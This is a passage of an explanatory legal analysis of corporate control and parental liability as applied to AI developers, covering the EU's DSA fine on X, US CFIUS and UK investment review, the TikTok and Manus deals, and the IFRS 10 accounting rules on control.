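The subsidiary's own business must also have a specific link to the subject of the infringement, a condition Kadri and Campbell discuss in *Subsidiary liability*. In Sumal's case, it would in principle be enough that the subsidiary sold the kind of goods the cartel covered. The Advocate General, who advises the Court, had proposed a stricter test under which the subsidiary's conduct must also have helped the infringement take effect, but the Court did not adopt it. The Court did accept that one parent may belong to several undertakings in different lines of business, so a subsidiary in an unrelated business does not have to pay.

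### Is this punishment without fault?

Critics object that the presumption is rebuttable only in theory. According to Kalintiri, no parent had successfully overturned it by 2018. Portielje, a Dutch foundation, persuaded the General Court (the new name of the Court of First Instance) in 2011, but the Court of Justice reversed that ruling. The few parents that escaped liability did so because the Commission had not explained its decision properly. According to an article on the legal news site Mondaq, the Court requires the Commission to say why a parent's evidence was insufficient, since otherwise nobody could rebut the presumption in practice.

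The other objection is that parents are held liable for offences in which they had no part. In 1969, in the first case of its kind, the Commission held the chemicals company ICI responsible because it had told its subsidiaries to raise prices. Kalintiri argues that the courts gradually stopped requiring any such connection between the parent and the offence, and that *Akzo Nobel* completed the change. She considers the "single undertaking" argument a fallacious justification for liability, and would prefer to hold parents liable for failing to exercise vigilance over their subsidiaries. A parent could then presumably defend itself by showing that it had supervised its subsidiary carefully, whereas at present such supervision may count against it as further evidence of influence.

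In *Akzo Nobel*, the Court held that the parent is not strictly liable, because the economic unit committed the offence and the parent is part of that unit. This reasoning will persuade only readers who already accept that the unit is the offender. The courts' practical arguments for the presumption of decisive influence are stronger. The parent and subsidiary know how they work together and the Commission does not, so it makes sense for them to produce the evidence. The presumption would also be useless if a bare assertion of independence were enough to rebut it.

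Most wholly owned subsidiaries probably do follow their parents' wishes, in which case most attempts at rebuttal should fail. The parents' record of losing therefore doesn't prove that the rule is unfair.

Kadri and Campbell write that authorities also pursue parents because a parent is more likely to be able to pay and because a fine at the top of a group deters the people who run it. Deterrence seems to me the better argument only where the owner can change how the subsidiary behaves, and decisive influence is a reasonable test of that. Ability to pay would justify fining any rich shareholder, however passive. Neither reason fits Sumal's claim very well, since a subsidiary cannot restrain its parent and may have less money. Stein (2022) questions the basis for making one member of a group answer for another's wrongdoing in such cases, although the ruling makes it easier for victims to sue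 a company in their own country.

### The fine on X

In December 2025 the Commission applied the doctrine outside competition law when it fined X (formerly Twitter) €120 million under the Digital Services Act, a 2022 EU law on online platforms. The offences concerned running a social network, not training or releasing an AI model. X gave paying subscribers a "verified" checkmark without meaningfully checking who they were, as Fabbri (2026) explains in *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*. X's archive of advertisements was slow and hard to search, and the company obstructed researchers who wanted access to public data.

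The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) has four addressees, all jointly and severally liable:

- X Internet Unlimited Company, the Irish company that provides X in the EU
- X Holdings, which owns the Irish company through other subsidiaries
- X.AI Holdings, which has owned X Holdings since March 2025 and also owns the AI developer xAI
- Elon Musk personally

The Act imposes duties and fines on the "provider" of a service but does not define the word. The Commission began with the word's everyday meaning, which it took to include any person, company or economic entity that provides a service. It noted that the Act regulates how a provider carries on an activity, whatever its legal structure. It also argued from the Act's purpose that, where a subsidiary runs a website but its parent takes the strategic decisions, only the parent can ensure that the website complies.

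The Commission found further support in the rules on fines, which depend on the provider's worldwide turnover. The Act takes its definition of turnover from the Merger Regulation, where the term applies to undertakings. The Commission concluded from all this that a provider can be a single economic unit made up of several companies and even their controlling shareholder.

The argument from purpose is persuasive, but the argument from turnover is weaker, because a rule that bases a fine on the size of a group does not necessarily make every owner in the group liable to pay it.

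Using this meaning, the Commission applied the *Akzo Nobel* presumption to the companies, each of which wholly owned the next, directly or indirectly. For Musk, it relied on information about his position in X.AI Holdings and on other evidence of control. Fabbri notes that the Commission did not publish the decision, and the copy that the US House Judiciary Committee released omits the information about Musk's position. A US court order described him as chairman, sole director and controlling shareholder of the company into which he merged Twitter in 2022. He had announced the paid checkmarks himself, and another of his posts suggested that he was involved in ending free access to Twitter's data. These posts are evidence that he controlled the activities in dispute, although the doctrine does not require proof of that.

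X had told the Commission in May 2025 that the Irish company would have exclusive authority over the service in the EU. The Commission recorded this but did not discuss it when it identified the provider. It did answer X's other objections, including the argument that the Act deliberately says "provider" and not "undertaking". The Commission replied that "undertaking" is a term specific to competition law. This reply is awkward because the Commission was itself using competition law's test for who belongs to an undertaking.

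X also relied on the *Sumal* judgment, arguing that the Commission had to show a specific link between each owner's business and the alleged offences. According to the Commission, this link is needed only when a subsidiary is held liable for its parent's conduct. It cited *Skanska*, a 2019 judgment, to show that none is needed when a parent is held liable for its subsidiary's conduct. But *Skanska* concerned claims against the successors of insolvent companies, as Kadri and Campbell note, so it is not an obvious authority on parents. *Akzo Nobel* supports the Commission better, because there the Court expressly did not require the parent's involvement.

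In 2024 the Commission initially treated SpaceX, Neuralink and The Boring Company as parts of the provider too, simply because Musk controlled them. Its final decision names only owners in the chain above the Irish company.

### The appeals

All four addressees challenged the decision before the General Court in February 2026. heise's *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations* lists a joint case by the Irish company and X Holdings (T-113/26) and separate cases by X.AI Holdings (T-120/26) and Musk (T-121/26). The US government numbers the joint case T-114/26. The Record's *Musk and X launch legal appeal against EU's record €120 million fine* reports four court listings, which may explain the difference.

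X.AI Holdings relies on eight pleas, or grounds of challenge, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026). Three of them dispute the Commission's reading of the rules on checkmarks, advertising and researchers' access. The others bear more directly on who should pay:

| Subject | What X.AI Holdings argues |
|---|---|
| Designation | The Commission never sent it a decision designating X as a very large platform, so it cannot be liable for breaking the duties that follow |
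| "Provider" | The word does not cover everyone with a shareholding or other link to the company that provides the service |
| Single economic unit | The doctrine has no basis in the Act, the Commission misapplied it, and holding an owner liable without any misuse of the corporate form breaches principles such as personal liability and the presumption of innocence |
| Rights of defence | The Commission did not properly notify it of the objections, disclose all the evidence or give it full access to the file |
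| The fine | The Commission gave inadequate reasons, used the wrong parameters, ignored the novelty of the alleged offence and fined the company for a period before its incorporation |

The plea about the single economic unit matters most for other owners. The EU's courts have for years rejected similar arguments based on personal liability in competition cases, so X.AI Holdings' best argument is probably that legislators never put the doctrine into this Act. Exceptions to limited liability are usually narrow, and the word "provider" is a weak basis for a new one. But companies could easily evade the Act if its duties applied only to a subsidiary that could not change the service.

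X.AI Holdings could also win on narrower grounds that would not settle whether the doctrine belongs in the Act. The Commission addressed its preliminary findings of July 2024 to the Irish company, X Holdings and Musk, but X.AI Holdings became the companies' parent only the following March. In competition cases the Commission must address its objections to the person it means to fine, as the Court said in *Akzo Nobel*. The plea about timing also has some force. The Act has applied to X since August 2023, and in the power cables case the Commission held Goldman liable only for the period in which it was Prysmian's parent.

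The cases were still pending in late September 2026. On 24 September the US government applied to intervene in support of X and Musk. It objected to the Commission's approach to the word "provider" and said the Commission had disregarded the separation between companies and shareholders, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026). The Commission replied the next day that it was ready to defend the fine in court, as Cook and Chan (2026) report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*. X has also been changing the service. In July the Commission accepted its plan to improve the advertising archive and researchers' access, according to *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026).

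### What it would mean for the owners of an AI developer

If the courts uphold the Commission's reasoning, a parent that wholly owns an AI developer could expect to share any fine the developer receives for breaking the Digital Services Act, even if the parent's own staff had never seen the product's safety tests. This could soon matter for an AI system, because in January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation under the same Act into X's use of Grok, xAI's chatbot. Price cites the investigation in testimony to the US House Judiciary Committee.

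OpenAI's owners would be in a different position because none of them holds all the shares. The Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group, but unless it also controls all the votes, the Commission would probably have to prove that the Foundation exercised decisive influence. As in the case against Goldman, the evidence might include board appointments, overlapping directors and regular oversight. The Foundation's nonprofit status would probably not protect it, since the definition of an undertaking does not depend on legal form and Portielje was also a foundation.

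Microsoft's much larger financial and commercial role would not by itself make it liable. The CMA found that Microsoft could not determine OpenAI's commercial policy, at least under the terms in force in early 2025, and a company cannot have exercised decisive influence it lacks. Banks and smaller investors would be even less likely to be liable.

A founder who controls a developer through a majority of the votes would face a greater risk of liability. Musk's appeal will test whether the Commission can fine such a person directly, beyond the money they invested in the company. Even a ruling against him would not automatically extend to the EU AI Act, which also uses the word "provider" but defines it separately.

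## How does foreign-investment review define control?

In foreign-investment review, a government looks at who is about to gain power over a sensitive business. It may attach conditions to the deal, forbid it or order the investor to sell, even if nobody has done anything wrong. By contrast, a parent company pays a competition fine after its subsidiary has broken the rules. Because foreign-investment review is preventive, its definitions of control are broad. Under the American definition, an investor with 7% of the votes can have control.

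### The American definition

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments led by the Treasury, reviews transactions that could give a foreign person control of an American business. The statute, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Authority to review certain mergers, acquisitions, and takeovers*, defines control as the power to "determine, direct, or decide important matters affecting an entity", whether or not the holder ever uses that power.

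CFIUS's regulations describe the sources of this power in *§ 800.208 Control*, available in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. The power may come from a majority of the votes, a "dominant minority", board seats, proxy votes, a special share, a contract, an informal arrangement to act together, or any other means. The regulation then lists ten matters that count as important. The AI examples in the right-hand column are illustrations and do not come from the regulation.

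| Power to decide on | What it could mean at an AI developer |
|---|---|
| Selling, leasing, pledging or otherwise transferring principal assets, tangible or intangible | Selling a model's weights or a computing cluster |
| Reorganisation, merger or dissolution | Turning a nonprofit's subsidiary into a public benefit corporation |
| Closing, moving or substantially altering production, operational or research facilities | Moving research to another country |
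| Major spending, new shares or debt, dividends, or the operating budget | Paying for a training run |
| New business lines or ventures | Starting to sell AI agents to hospitals |
| Entering, ending or not performing significant contracts | Leaving a cloud supplier |
| Policies on non-public technical, financial or proprietary information | Deciding who may see the weights |
| Appointing or dismissing officers and senior managers | Replacing the chief executive |
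| Appointing or dismissing staff with access to critical or sensitive technology, or to classified information | Dismissing the researchers who work on the newest model |
| Changing the company's constitution on any of these matters | Removing a safety committee's say over research spending |

The list is open-ended because it also covers "similarly important matters." It is closer to an AI developer's daily work than merger law is. The CMA considers who can influence a company's strategy in the market, while CFIUS also considers who can decide how the company protects its technical secrets and which engineers have access to them. An investor with that power could have control even with no say over prices or products.

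However, the list does not include safety testing or the release of a model. To count, a veto over releases would have to qualify as power over new business lines or over a similarly important matter. It probably would, at least at a company whose business depends on releasing models.

Six protections for minority investors do not give control by themselves:

- preventing the sale or pledge of all or substantially all of the company's assets, or a voluntary bankruptcy or liquidation
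- preventing contracts with the majority investors or their affiliates
- preventing the company from guaranteeing those investors' debts
- buying more shares to avoid dilution when the company issues new ones
- preventing changes to the rights of the investor's own class of shares
- preventing changes to the company's constitution on any of these five subjects

These exemptions are narrower than the European Commission's category of protective rights, which includes vetoes over changes to a company's statutes generally. An investor's right to block the sale of one model's weights would fall outside the American list, unless that model were nearly everything the developer owned. CFIUS decides case by case whether other protections confer control.

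### Small stakes and shared power

In the regulation's examples, the size of a stake matters little. A private equity fund that buys 7% of a company's voting shares, together with the right to terminate its significant contracts, controls the company. An investor with 9% also has control if it can veto important matters, including the dismissal of senior executives. But an investor with 13%, one of seven board seats and only the listed protections does not have control, if there are no other relevant facts. An investor with 20% that has irrevocably agreed to remain passive also lacks control, even if it can still prevent the company from making deals with the majority investors or guaranteeing their debts.

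The 20% example is nearly circular, since it assumes an agreement that "completely precludes" the investor from controlling the company. The 7% and 9% examples are more informative, because in each a right over one or two of the ten matters is enough to give the investor control. SoftBank's expected stake in OpenAI matches the 13% example, but whether SoftBank would have control under this test depends on its contractual rights, not the percentage.

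Investors can also acquire control together. In one example, an American investor owns half of a company's votes and five unrelated foreign investors own 10% each. The five control the company if they financed their investment jointly and vote as a bloc, but not if they have no formal or informal arrangement with each other.

In the regulation's last pair of examples, two limited partners each hold 49% of an investment partnership, and a general partner holds the remaining 2% but has sole authority over all important matters. In the first example, the general partner alone controls the partnership and its fund. The second example is the same except that each limited partner has a veto over major investments and a say in who represents the fund on the boards of the companies it owns, so all three partners have control.

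EU merger law similarly recognizes joint control. A foreign investor in a frontier AI developer cannot avoid review just because someone else has more power over the company. For example, a foreign shareholder with the right to end OpenAI's main compute contract could have control alongside the OpenAI Foundation.

### Why the threshold is so low

Some commenters on the 2019 draft of these rules objected that the threshold for control was too low and discouraged foreign investment. The Treasury Department's *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2020) kept the definition. The department replied that Congress had preserved CFIUS's power over any transaction that could result in foreign control and had not asked for a narrower test. It added that changing a well-established standard while so much else in the rules was changing would make deals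 less predictable. It also declined to define "national security".

This reply explains why the definition survived but hardly defends it. A better defence is that a finding of control only allows CFIUS to examine a deal. The committee must still decide whether the deal threatens national security. An investor that CFIUS wrongly treats as having control faces delay, legal costs and perhaps unnecessary conditions. If CFIUS misses a dangerous investor, a foreign government may obtain technology, such as a model's weights, that nobody can get back.

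The words "whether or not exercised" also make more sense in foreign-investment review than they would in a claim for damages. The investor has no control to exercise until the deal closes, so a test that required proof of actual influence could never stop a purchase in advance.

None of this would justify holding the same people liable for harm. In the partnership example, three parties have control because each can decide or block important matters. If control brought liability, a limited partner that had never used its veto would be liable for everything the partnership did. CFIUS can call all three controllers because it isn't blaming any of them.

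### Access and influence below control

Since 2020, CFIUS has also been able to review some investments that give no control at all. According to FindLaw's *§ 31.800.211 Covered investment*, the target must be a "TID U.S. business", which stands for technology, infrastructure and data. The investment must also give the foreign investor at least one of the following:

- access to important technical information that is not public
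- a seat on the board, an observer's seat, or the right to nominate someone to the board
- any involvement, beyond voting its shares, in substantive decisions about sensitive personal data, critical technologies or critical infrastructure

The investor with 13% and one board seat thus lacks control under the test, but CFIUS may still review the investment. The board seat alone is enough for a review if the company or one of its subsidiaries designs a critical technology. The right to appoint a nonvoting observer is also enough. Microsoft had such an observer at OpenAI for a few months, and a foreign company in that position could have faced a review on that basis alone.

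News of a company's progress does not by itself give an investor access to material nonpublic technical information. In an example from FindLaw's *§ 31.800.232 Material nonpublic technical information*, a company tells an investing fund when it has completed a demonstration prototype but gives no technical details, so the fund does not have this access. By the same reasoning, an AI developer could presumably tell its investors that a training run had finished, but not how it had trained the model.

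For technology, this category covers decisions on "use, development, acquisition, or release", which is close to control of an activity. A foreign investor with a say in how a developer builds one model could face a review even if it had no influence over the rest of the business. However, "release" may mean disclosing the technology to outsiders rather than launching a product.

Whether a frontier model counts as a critical technology depends on other lists. eCFR's *§ 800.215 Critical technologies* covers military equipment, certain items under export controls, nuclear technology, dangerous biological agents and toxins, and emerging technologies that the government has decided to control, but it does not mention AI. A model's status can therefore change when the export rules do. In January 2025 the US government introduced an export control on the weights of the most capable closed models,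 and in May it announced it would rescind the rule. Even if its model is not a critical technology, a developer with a popular chatbot may qualify as a TID business because of the personal data it holds.

Certain investors from close allies are exempt from this category. The Treasury refused to extend the exemption to investments that do give control, so even a British or Canadian buyer of an American AI developer would face the ordinary test.

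Many investors in young companies buy interests that will convert into shares later. The Treasury Department explained that such a purchase is not reviewable if it brings neither control nor any of the three kinds of access or influence. CFIUS normally counts the rights that come with the shares only when the investor converts its interest, but in some circumstances it can count them from the start.

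### Shares, influence and assets in the UK

The UK's *National Security and Investment Act 2021* separates control of a company from control of an asset. A person gains control of a company in any of four ways:

1. Their shareholding rises above 25%, rises above 50%, or reaches 75%.
2. Their share of the votes passes one of the same thresholds.
3. They acquire enough votes to pass or block any class of resolution governing the company's affairs.
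4. They become able "materially to influence" the company's policy, the lowest level of control in UK merger law.

Under the *National Security and Investment Act 2021*, buyers must notify the government before they gain control of a business through shares or votes in certain sectors, including AI. Buyers who gain only material influence don't have to notify, but ministers can still call the deal in for review. The Act allows this if the deal "may give rise to a risk to national security", so ministers don't have to wait for evidence of harm. If someone holds an option to buy shares later, ministers consider how likely they are to use it.

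The Act applies equally to British and foreign buyers, so it is not strictly a law on foreign investment (Ashurst, *UK national security and investment control regime*). A British cloud company that acquired influence over a British AI developer could face the same review as a foreign one.

The rules on assets are more unusual. An asset can be land, movable property, or "ideas, information or techniques" with industrial, commercial or other economic value. The Act's examples include trade secrets, databases, source code, algorithms and software, but not model weights. Weights very probably qualify anyway, because the list is not exhaustive, weights are information of great economic value, and most developers keep those of their best models secret. Weights outside the UK count only if someone uses them in connection with activities in the UK or to supply people there.

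Someone gains control of an asset by acquiring a right or interest in it, or in relation to it, that lets them use it, use it more than before, or direct how others use it. "Use" includes altering, disposing of and destroying the asset. A company that obtains a licence to run and fine-tune a model on its own machines would therefore gain control of the weights, even if the licence were not exclusive and the company acquired no shares in the developer. Several licensees could each control the same weights at once. It is less clear whether a hospital that only sends queries to a model in someone else's data centre has a right "in relation to" the weights.

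Taken literally, the definition would also cover any business that downloads published weights under an open licence, though individuals who acquire an asset for purposes outside their trade are generally exempt. In practice, the requirement of a national security risk should exclude almost all such downloads. Imperial College London's guidance, *National Security and Investment Act 2021*, explains that buyers of assets have no duty to notify the government, so no one has to report these downloads.

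The British test comes closer than any company-law test to describing who can operate a model, but it covers only those who have acquired a right or interest in the model's weights. It therefore omits a thief who can use stolen weights.

### Control in the EU's and China's rules

EU governments decide for themselves whether to block a foreign investment. The EU's 2019 screening regulation covers investments that create lasting and direct links with a business in the EU, including those that allow effective participation in its management or control. It sets no minimum ownership percentage and doesn't require full control. It also lists AI among the critical technologies that governments may consider when screening an investment.

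The revised regulation that EU legislators agreed on in December 2025 requires every member state to screen investments in a common set of sensitive fields, including AI. It also extends screening to purchases by EU companies that a foreign investor controls. Control therefore helps determine who counts as a foreign buyer, as well as what the buyer acquires. Without this extension, an American or Chinese company could avoid screening by buying a French AI developer through a subsidiary in Ireland.

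China's 2020 security review measures, available in English in UNCTAD's *Investment Laws Navigator*, require foreign investors to report an investment in key technologies or important internet services before making it if it would give them "actual control". An investor has actual control if it holds more than 50% of the company. It also has actual control with a smaller holding if its votes can significantly affect board or shareholder decisions, or if it can otherwise significantly affect the company's business decisions, personnel, finance or technology.

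"Significant impact" seems closer to the UK's "material influence" than to the EU's "decisive influence". Because the definition also mentions technology, a foreign partner that could significantly affect how a Chinese developer trains its models might have actual control of the developer without owning any of it.

### TikTok: who may train the algorithm

The recommendation algorithm of the video app TikTok, which chooses what each user sees, is a trained model, though TikTok is not a frontier AI system. The American dispute over TikTok came to be about who may train and run that model.

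ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, bought the American app Musical.ly in 2017 and merged it into TikTok. CFIUS reviewed the purchase afterwards, and in August 2020 the president ordered ByteDance to sell the American business. In 2024 Congress passed a law that would in effect ban TikTok from the US unless ByteDance gave it up. That law uses a much cruder test of control than CFIUS does. An app can count as controlled by a foreign adversary if people or companies from a listed country own at least 20% of the business behind it.

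To escape the ban, ByteDance had to reduce its stake, and the sale had to prevent any "operational relationship" between the American business and its former owners. The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14352* (2025) notes that this includes cooperation in running a recommendation algorithm and agreements to share data. Congress thus made the ban depend on both who owns the company and who takes part in its operations.

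In that September 2025 order, President Trump decided that a planned joint venture would meet both conditions. ByteDance would own less than 20% of the joint venture, which would control content decisions and the operation of the algorithm and code. American security partners would monitor software updates, algorithms and data flows.

The TikTok USDS Joint Venture started in January 2026. Its founding announcement described who does what but did not mention who owns the algorithm. Trivium China's *TikTok announces deal to keep its US operation* (2026) reports that ByteDance keeps the intellectual property and licenses it to the venture for a fee, according to a December memo from TikTok's chief executive, Shou Chew.

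| Activity | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Retraining, testing and updating the algorithm on American users' data | The joint venture |
| Hosting the algorithm and the data | Oracle, in its American cloud |
| Reviewing the source code | The joint venture, with Oracle's help |
| Deciding what content to remove | The joint venture |
| Advertising, e-commerce and marketing | TikTok's global business, through its American companies |
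| Making the app work with TikTok elsewhere | TikTok's global business, through its American companies |
| Owning the algorithm's intellectual property | ByteDance, according to Chew's memo |

The documents differ slightly on who retrains the models. The order can be read as requiring the security partners themselves to do it, whereas the announcement assigns the task to the joint venture, with Oracle helping it review code. In either case, ByteDance does not retrain the American model, although it presumably designed the model the venture started from.

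ByteDance keeps 19.9%, just under the law's limit, and is still the largest single shareholder. Oracle, the American investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX hold 15% each. Chew has one of the seven board seats. On those facts alone, ByteDance looks much like the investor in the CFIUS regulation who had 13% and one of seven seats but did not have control.

The licence could change that assessment. If ByteDance could end it, or refuse to supply improvements that the app needed, it might be able to decide an important matter by contract, which is control under CFIUS's definition. Much would depend on terms that the joint venture's announcement does not cover. The licence also raises the question of whether the two companies are cooperating over the algorithm. The more often the algorithm needs updates from ByteDance, the harder it is to argue that ByteDance has handed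 over a finished product and takes no part in operating it. Congress left that judgment to the president, who made his determination before the parties had signed the final agreements.

Sceptics think ByteDance conceded little. According to Trivium China, the company lost only majority control of the entity that oversees data security. Fortune (2026) reported that the venture would keep generating meaningful revenue for ByteDance and closely resembled a plan ByteDance had proposed years before. But revenue is weak evidence of control, because a licensor can earn a great deal from a model it is not allowed to access or change.

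A more serious weakness is that Oracle, the main inspector, has a financial interest in the business it inspects. It hosts the algorithm and helps to check the code, but it also owns 15% of the venture and has an executive on the board. The order seems to account for this problem. It provides for an agreement between CFIUS and some of the investors to align those investors' economic incentives with the security terms, and it allows the security partners to share information with the government.

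Officials have since had to decide what ByteDance's 19.9% stake means under another law, a 2022 act that banned TikTok from government devices. In July 2026, government lawyers concluded that the ban no longer applied because ByteDance no longer owned the app. Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026) mocks this reading of "owned". The lawyers' view is defensible if owning a company means owning most of it, but whether the ban applies depends on an undefined word.

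### Manus: a Chinese project in a Singaporean company

China's review of Meta's purchase of Manus raised a different difficulty. Meta clearly gained control, because it bought the whole business, but it was harder to establish what it had gained control of and whether that was Chinese.

Manus is an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out tasks for a user. A Chinese disputes lawyer traces its history in an analysis published by the legal directory Chambers. Engineers at a Beijing company founded in 2022 reportedly developed the early version. A Singaporean company, Butterfly Effect Pte. Ltd., became its official developer, and in mid-2025 the headquarters and most of the staff in China moved to Singapore. On 29 December 2025, Manus announced that it was joining Meta. Press reports put the price at $2 billion to $2.5 billion, but the companies never confirmed it.

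In January, China's Commerce Ministry said it would assess whether the deal complied with rules on export controls, technology transfer, outbound investment and data. On 27 April 2026 a different body, the foreign-investment review office at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, prohibited the investment and ordered the parties to withdraw from the deal. *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* (Crellin, 2026) describes the decision as a one-line statement. The decision gave no reasons, and Chinese law allows no appeal. According to *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026), it was probably the first publicly reported prohibition of a foreign takeover in China's AI sector under the current measures.

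The measures apply to investment within China, including indirect investment, so they could cover an American company's purchase of a Singaporean one. The lawyer writing for Chambers suggests that the office treated Manus as a technology project that began in China and remained the same project after its owners moved it. As evidence, the lawyer cites the office's reference to the acquisition of the Manus "project" rather than of shares in a particular company.

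The history of Manus supports this theory better than the wording does. Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026), the state news agency's English report, refers to "the Manus acquisition project", which may simply mean the deal. The lawyer also concedes that the decision does not identify which companies, technologies, data or staff made up the project. If the theory is right, China looked at where people did the work and gave little weight to where the company that owned the results was registered. Other developers that began in China and moved abroad could face the same treatment. According to the analysis, China also had a motive besides security, which was to discourage Chinese founders from building a product at home and selling it to an American company.

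O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026) notes that the remedy was difficult because the deal had closed in December and Meta had already integrated Manus's operations. The Chinese measures require the parties to a prohibited investment to dispose of the shares or assets and restore the earlier state of affairs. Returning shares is much easier than separating merged teams or erasing what a company has learned from another's technology.

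By June, Meta had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus, according to *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026). In August, Manus announced that it would resume independent operations, according to *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* (CNA, 2026). The company told users that some data from its months under Meta would be deleted, and that they would have to back it up and restore it themselves.

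## How do accounting rules decide who controls an entity?

Merger authorities and foreign-investment reviewers consider control when a deal might change it, but accountants have to consider it every time a company publishes its accounts. This is because a parent must normally consolidate each company it controls, adding the subsidiary's assets, debts, income and costs to its own and reporting the group as a single business. Otherwise a company could hide its borrowing from its shareholders by having a subsidiary borrow instead.

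Consolidation also removes whatever the members of a group owe each other or own in each other. For example, before its flotation in November 2026, Anthropic put about 847 million of its own shares into its Public Benefit Fund, and a wholly owned subsidiary holds them. The shares legally exist but do not count in the accounts, as Cape Fear Advisors explains in *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (2026). At the offer price of $83, leaving them out lowers the total value of Anthropic's shares from about $1.10 trillion to $1.03 trillion.

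The main international definition of control comes from the IASB's *IFRS 10 Consolidated Financial Statements* (2011). The IASB, or International Accounting Standards Board, wrote it to replace an older standard and a separate interpretation on special-purpose entities. Australia's standards board, the AASB (2011), adopted the text with a few local additions. An investor, which here means anyone involved with an entity and not only a shareholder, controls the entity if it has all of the following:

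1. power, meaning existing rights that give it the current ability to direct the entity's relevant activities
2. variable returns, meaning gains or losses that can change with the entity's performance
3. the ability to use its power to change the size of its own returns

### Power over the relevant activities

Relevant activities are those that significantly affect the entity's returns. The standard's examples include buying and selling, choosing assets, research and development, and raising money. An investor may direct them by setting the budget or appointing and dismissing senior managers. At an AI developer, the relevant activities would surely include training new models, securing compute and selling access to finished models.

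As in merger law, an investor can have power without using it. But the rights that give it power must be "substantive", meaning that the investor can exercise them in practice. Heavy financial penalties, a lack of necessary information, or a lack of other managers willing and able to take over can prevent this. OpenAI's board faced a problem similar to the last of these in 2023, when it dismissed Altman and nearly all the staff threatened to follow him.

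When different investors direct different activities, the one whose activities most affect the entity's returns has power over it. In one of the standard's examples, two investors set up a company to sell a medical product. One makes every decision about developing the product and getting a regulator's approval, and the other makes every decision about manufacturing and marketing it. To determine which of them has power, the investors consider where the profit comes from, how uncertain the approval is and who controls the product once development succeeds.

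A joint venture in which one partner trained a model and the other deployed it would raise the same problem. Accountants would have to decide whether training or deployment mattered more to the venture's profits, and the partner responsible for the other activity would not have control. This is a sensible way to decide whose accounts should include the venture, but using it to assign responsibility for harm would excuse that partner for a reason unrelated to the harm.

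### Control with a minority of the votes

An investor with more than half of the votes usually has power, but one with fewer may also have it, depending on how the other votes are distributed and what other rights the investor has. The AASB text gives several examples.

| Investor's position | Other voters | Power? |
|---|---|---|
| 48% | Thousands, none with more than 1% | Yes |
| 45% | Two with 26% each, three with 1% each | No |
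| 45% | Eleven with 5% each | Unclear from the votes alone |
| 40%, and a contractual right to appoint, dismiss and set the pay of managers | Twelve with 5% each | Yes |
| 35% | Three with 5% each, the rest with no more than 1% each; 75% of all votes cast at recent meetings | No |
| One third, and debt it could convert to reach 60% | Two with one third each | Yes |
| 30%, and an option to reach 65% at a price far too high to be worth paying | One with 70% | No |

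The holder of 48% would lose a vote only if thousands of unconnected shareholders organised against it. In the first 45% case, two other shareholders can together outvote the investor. The investor with 35% falls just short, because at a turnout of 75% it needs more than 37.5% to win. Its past wins don't show that it has control if they depended on other shareholders happening to vote the same way.

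An investor that has considered all the evidence and still can't tell whether it has power over an entity does not have control under the accounting rules. CFIUS has reason to find control in unclear cases, because that finding only lets it examine a deal.

Protective rights do not give their holder power over an entity or prevent anyone else from having it. They concern fundamental changes to the business or apply in exceptional circumstances. Examples are a lender's right to stop a borrower from taking on much more risk and a minority shareholder's right to approve unusually large capital spending.

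Under accounting rules, a veto over the relevant activities may stop the majority owner from having control, because the owner can no longer direct those activities alone, but it does not give control to the holder of the veto. Under EU merger law, by contrast, a veto over the budget usually gives its holder decisive influence, which counts as control.

Economic dependence counts for less than in UK merger law, and without other rights it does not give an investor power. An investor's interest may be more than passive if the company relies on it for funding, critical technology or essential services, or if its share of the returns is much larger than its share of the votes. But the standard gives more weight to evidence that the investor can actually direct the company, such as an ability to choose the managers without a contractual right to do so.

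### Entities that run by contract

Some entities need hardly any decisions because their founding contracts settle in advance what they will buy and whom they will pay. Shareholders vote only on administrative matters, so to decide who controls the entity, accountants have to look at the contracts and at what the founders designed it to do.

In the standard's example, a company's only business is to buy receivables, which are debts that customers owe to other businesses. It collects the payments and passes them on to its investors, which takes no judgment. If a debtor defaults, the company automatically transfers the debt to one investor under a separate agreement, and that investor decides how to recover the money. Managing defaulted debts is the only relevant activity because no other decision can significantly change the returns. That investor therefore has power over the company, even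 though it manages the defaulted debts outside the company. In a simpler version, whoever has the right to manage defaulted debts has power even if no debtor has defaulted.

So a power is not protective just because it depends on a future event. Suppose a company owned nothing but the weights of one finished model, and contracts fixed its customers, prices and permitted uses of the model. If one party could take over whenever the model turned out to be dangerous, and that was the only decision left to make, that party would have power over the company from the start. An ordinary AI developer is different because its managers make decisions every day that affect its profits.

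Accountants may also have to treat part of a company as a separate entity, often called a silo. Under paragraphs B76 to B79, this happens only if particular assets are the sole source of payment for particular liabilities, and nobody else has any claim on those assets or the money they produce. A company might own three data centres, each financed by its own lenders, who could claim nothing from the other two. If an AI developer controlled one of these silos, it would consolidate that data centre alone, and everybody else would exclude it when assessing who controlled the rest of the company.

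A model inside a larger developer would rarely be a silo, because the developer normally uses the income from one model to pay for the next, and someone harmed by the model could usually claim against all of the developer's assets.

### Variable returns, and deciding for others

The condition of having variable returns is much easier to meet than the condition of having power. Dividends and changes in the value of shares count. Interest at a fixed rate also counts, since the borrower might default, and so does a fixed fee for managing an entity. So do benefits that other investors do not get, such as scarce supplies, proprietary knowledge or savings from combining operations. A cloud company that gets early access to a developer's models could therefore have variable returns even if it owned no shares. Almost anyone with a financial interest in a developer meets this condition, but a body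 with no such interest does not.

The link between power and returns exists mainly to deal with people who make decisions on behalf of others. A decision maker that acts primarily for somebody else's benefit is an agent and does not control the entity it manages, while one that acts on its own account is a principal. If one party alone can remove the decision maker without giving a reason, the decision maker is an agent. Otherwise accountants weigh how much discretion it has, what rights others hold, how it is paid and how much it stands to gain or lose. It cannot be an agent if its pay is out of line with its services or the market.

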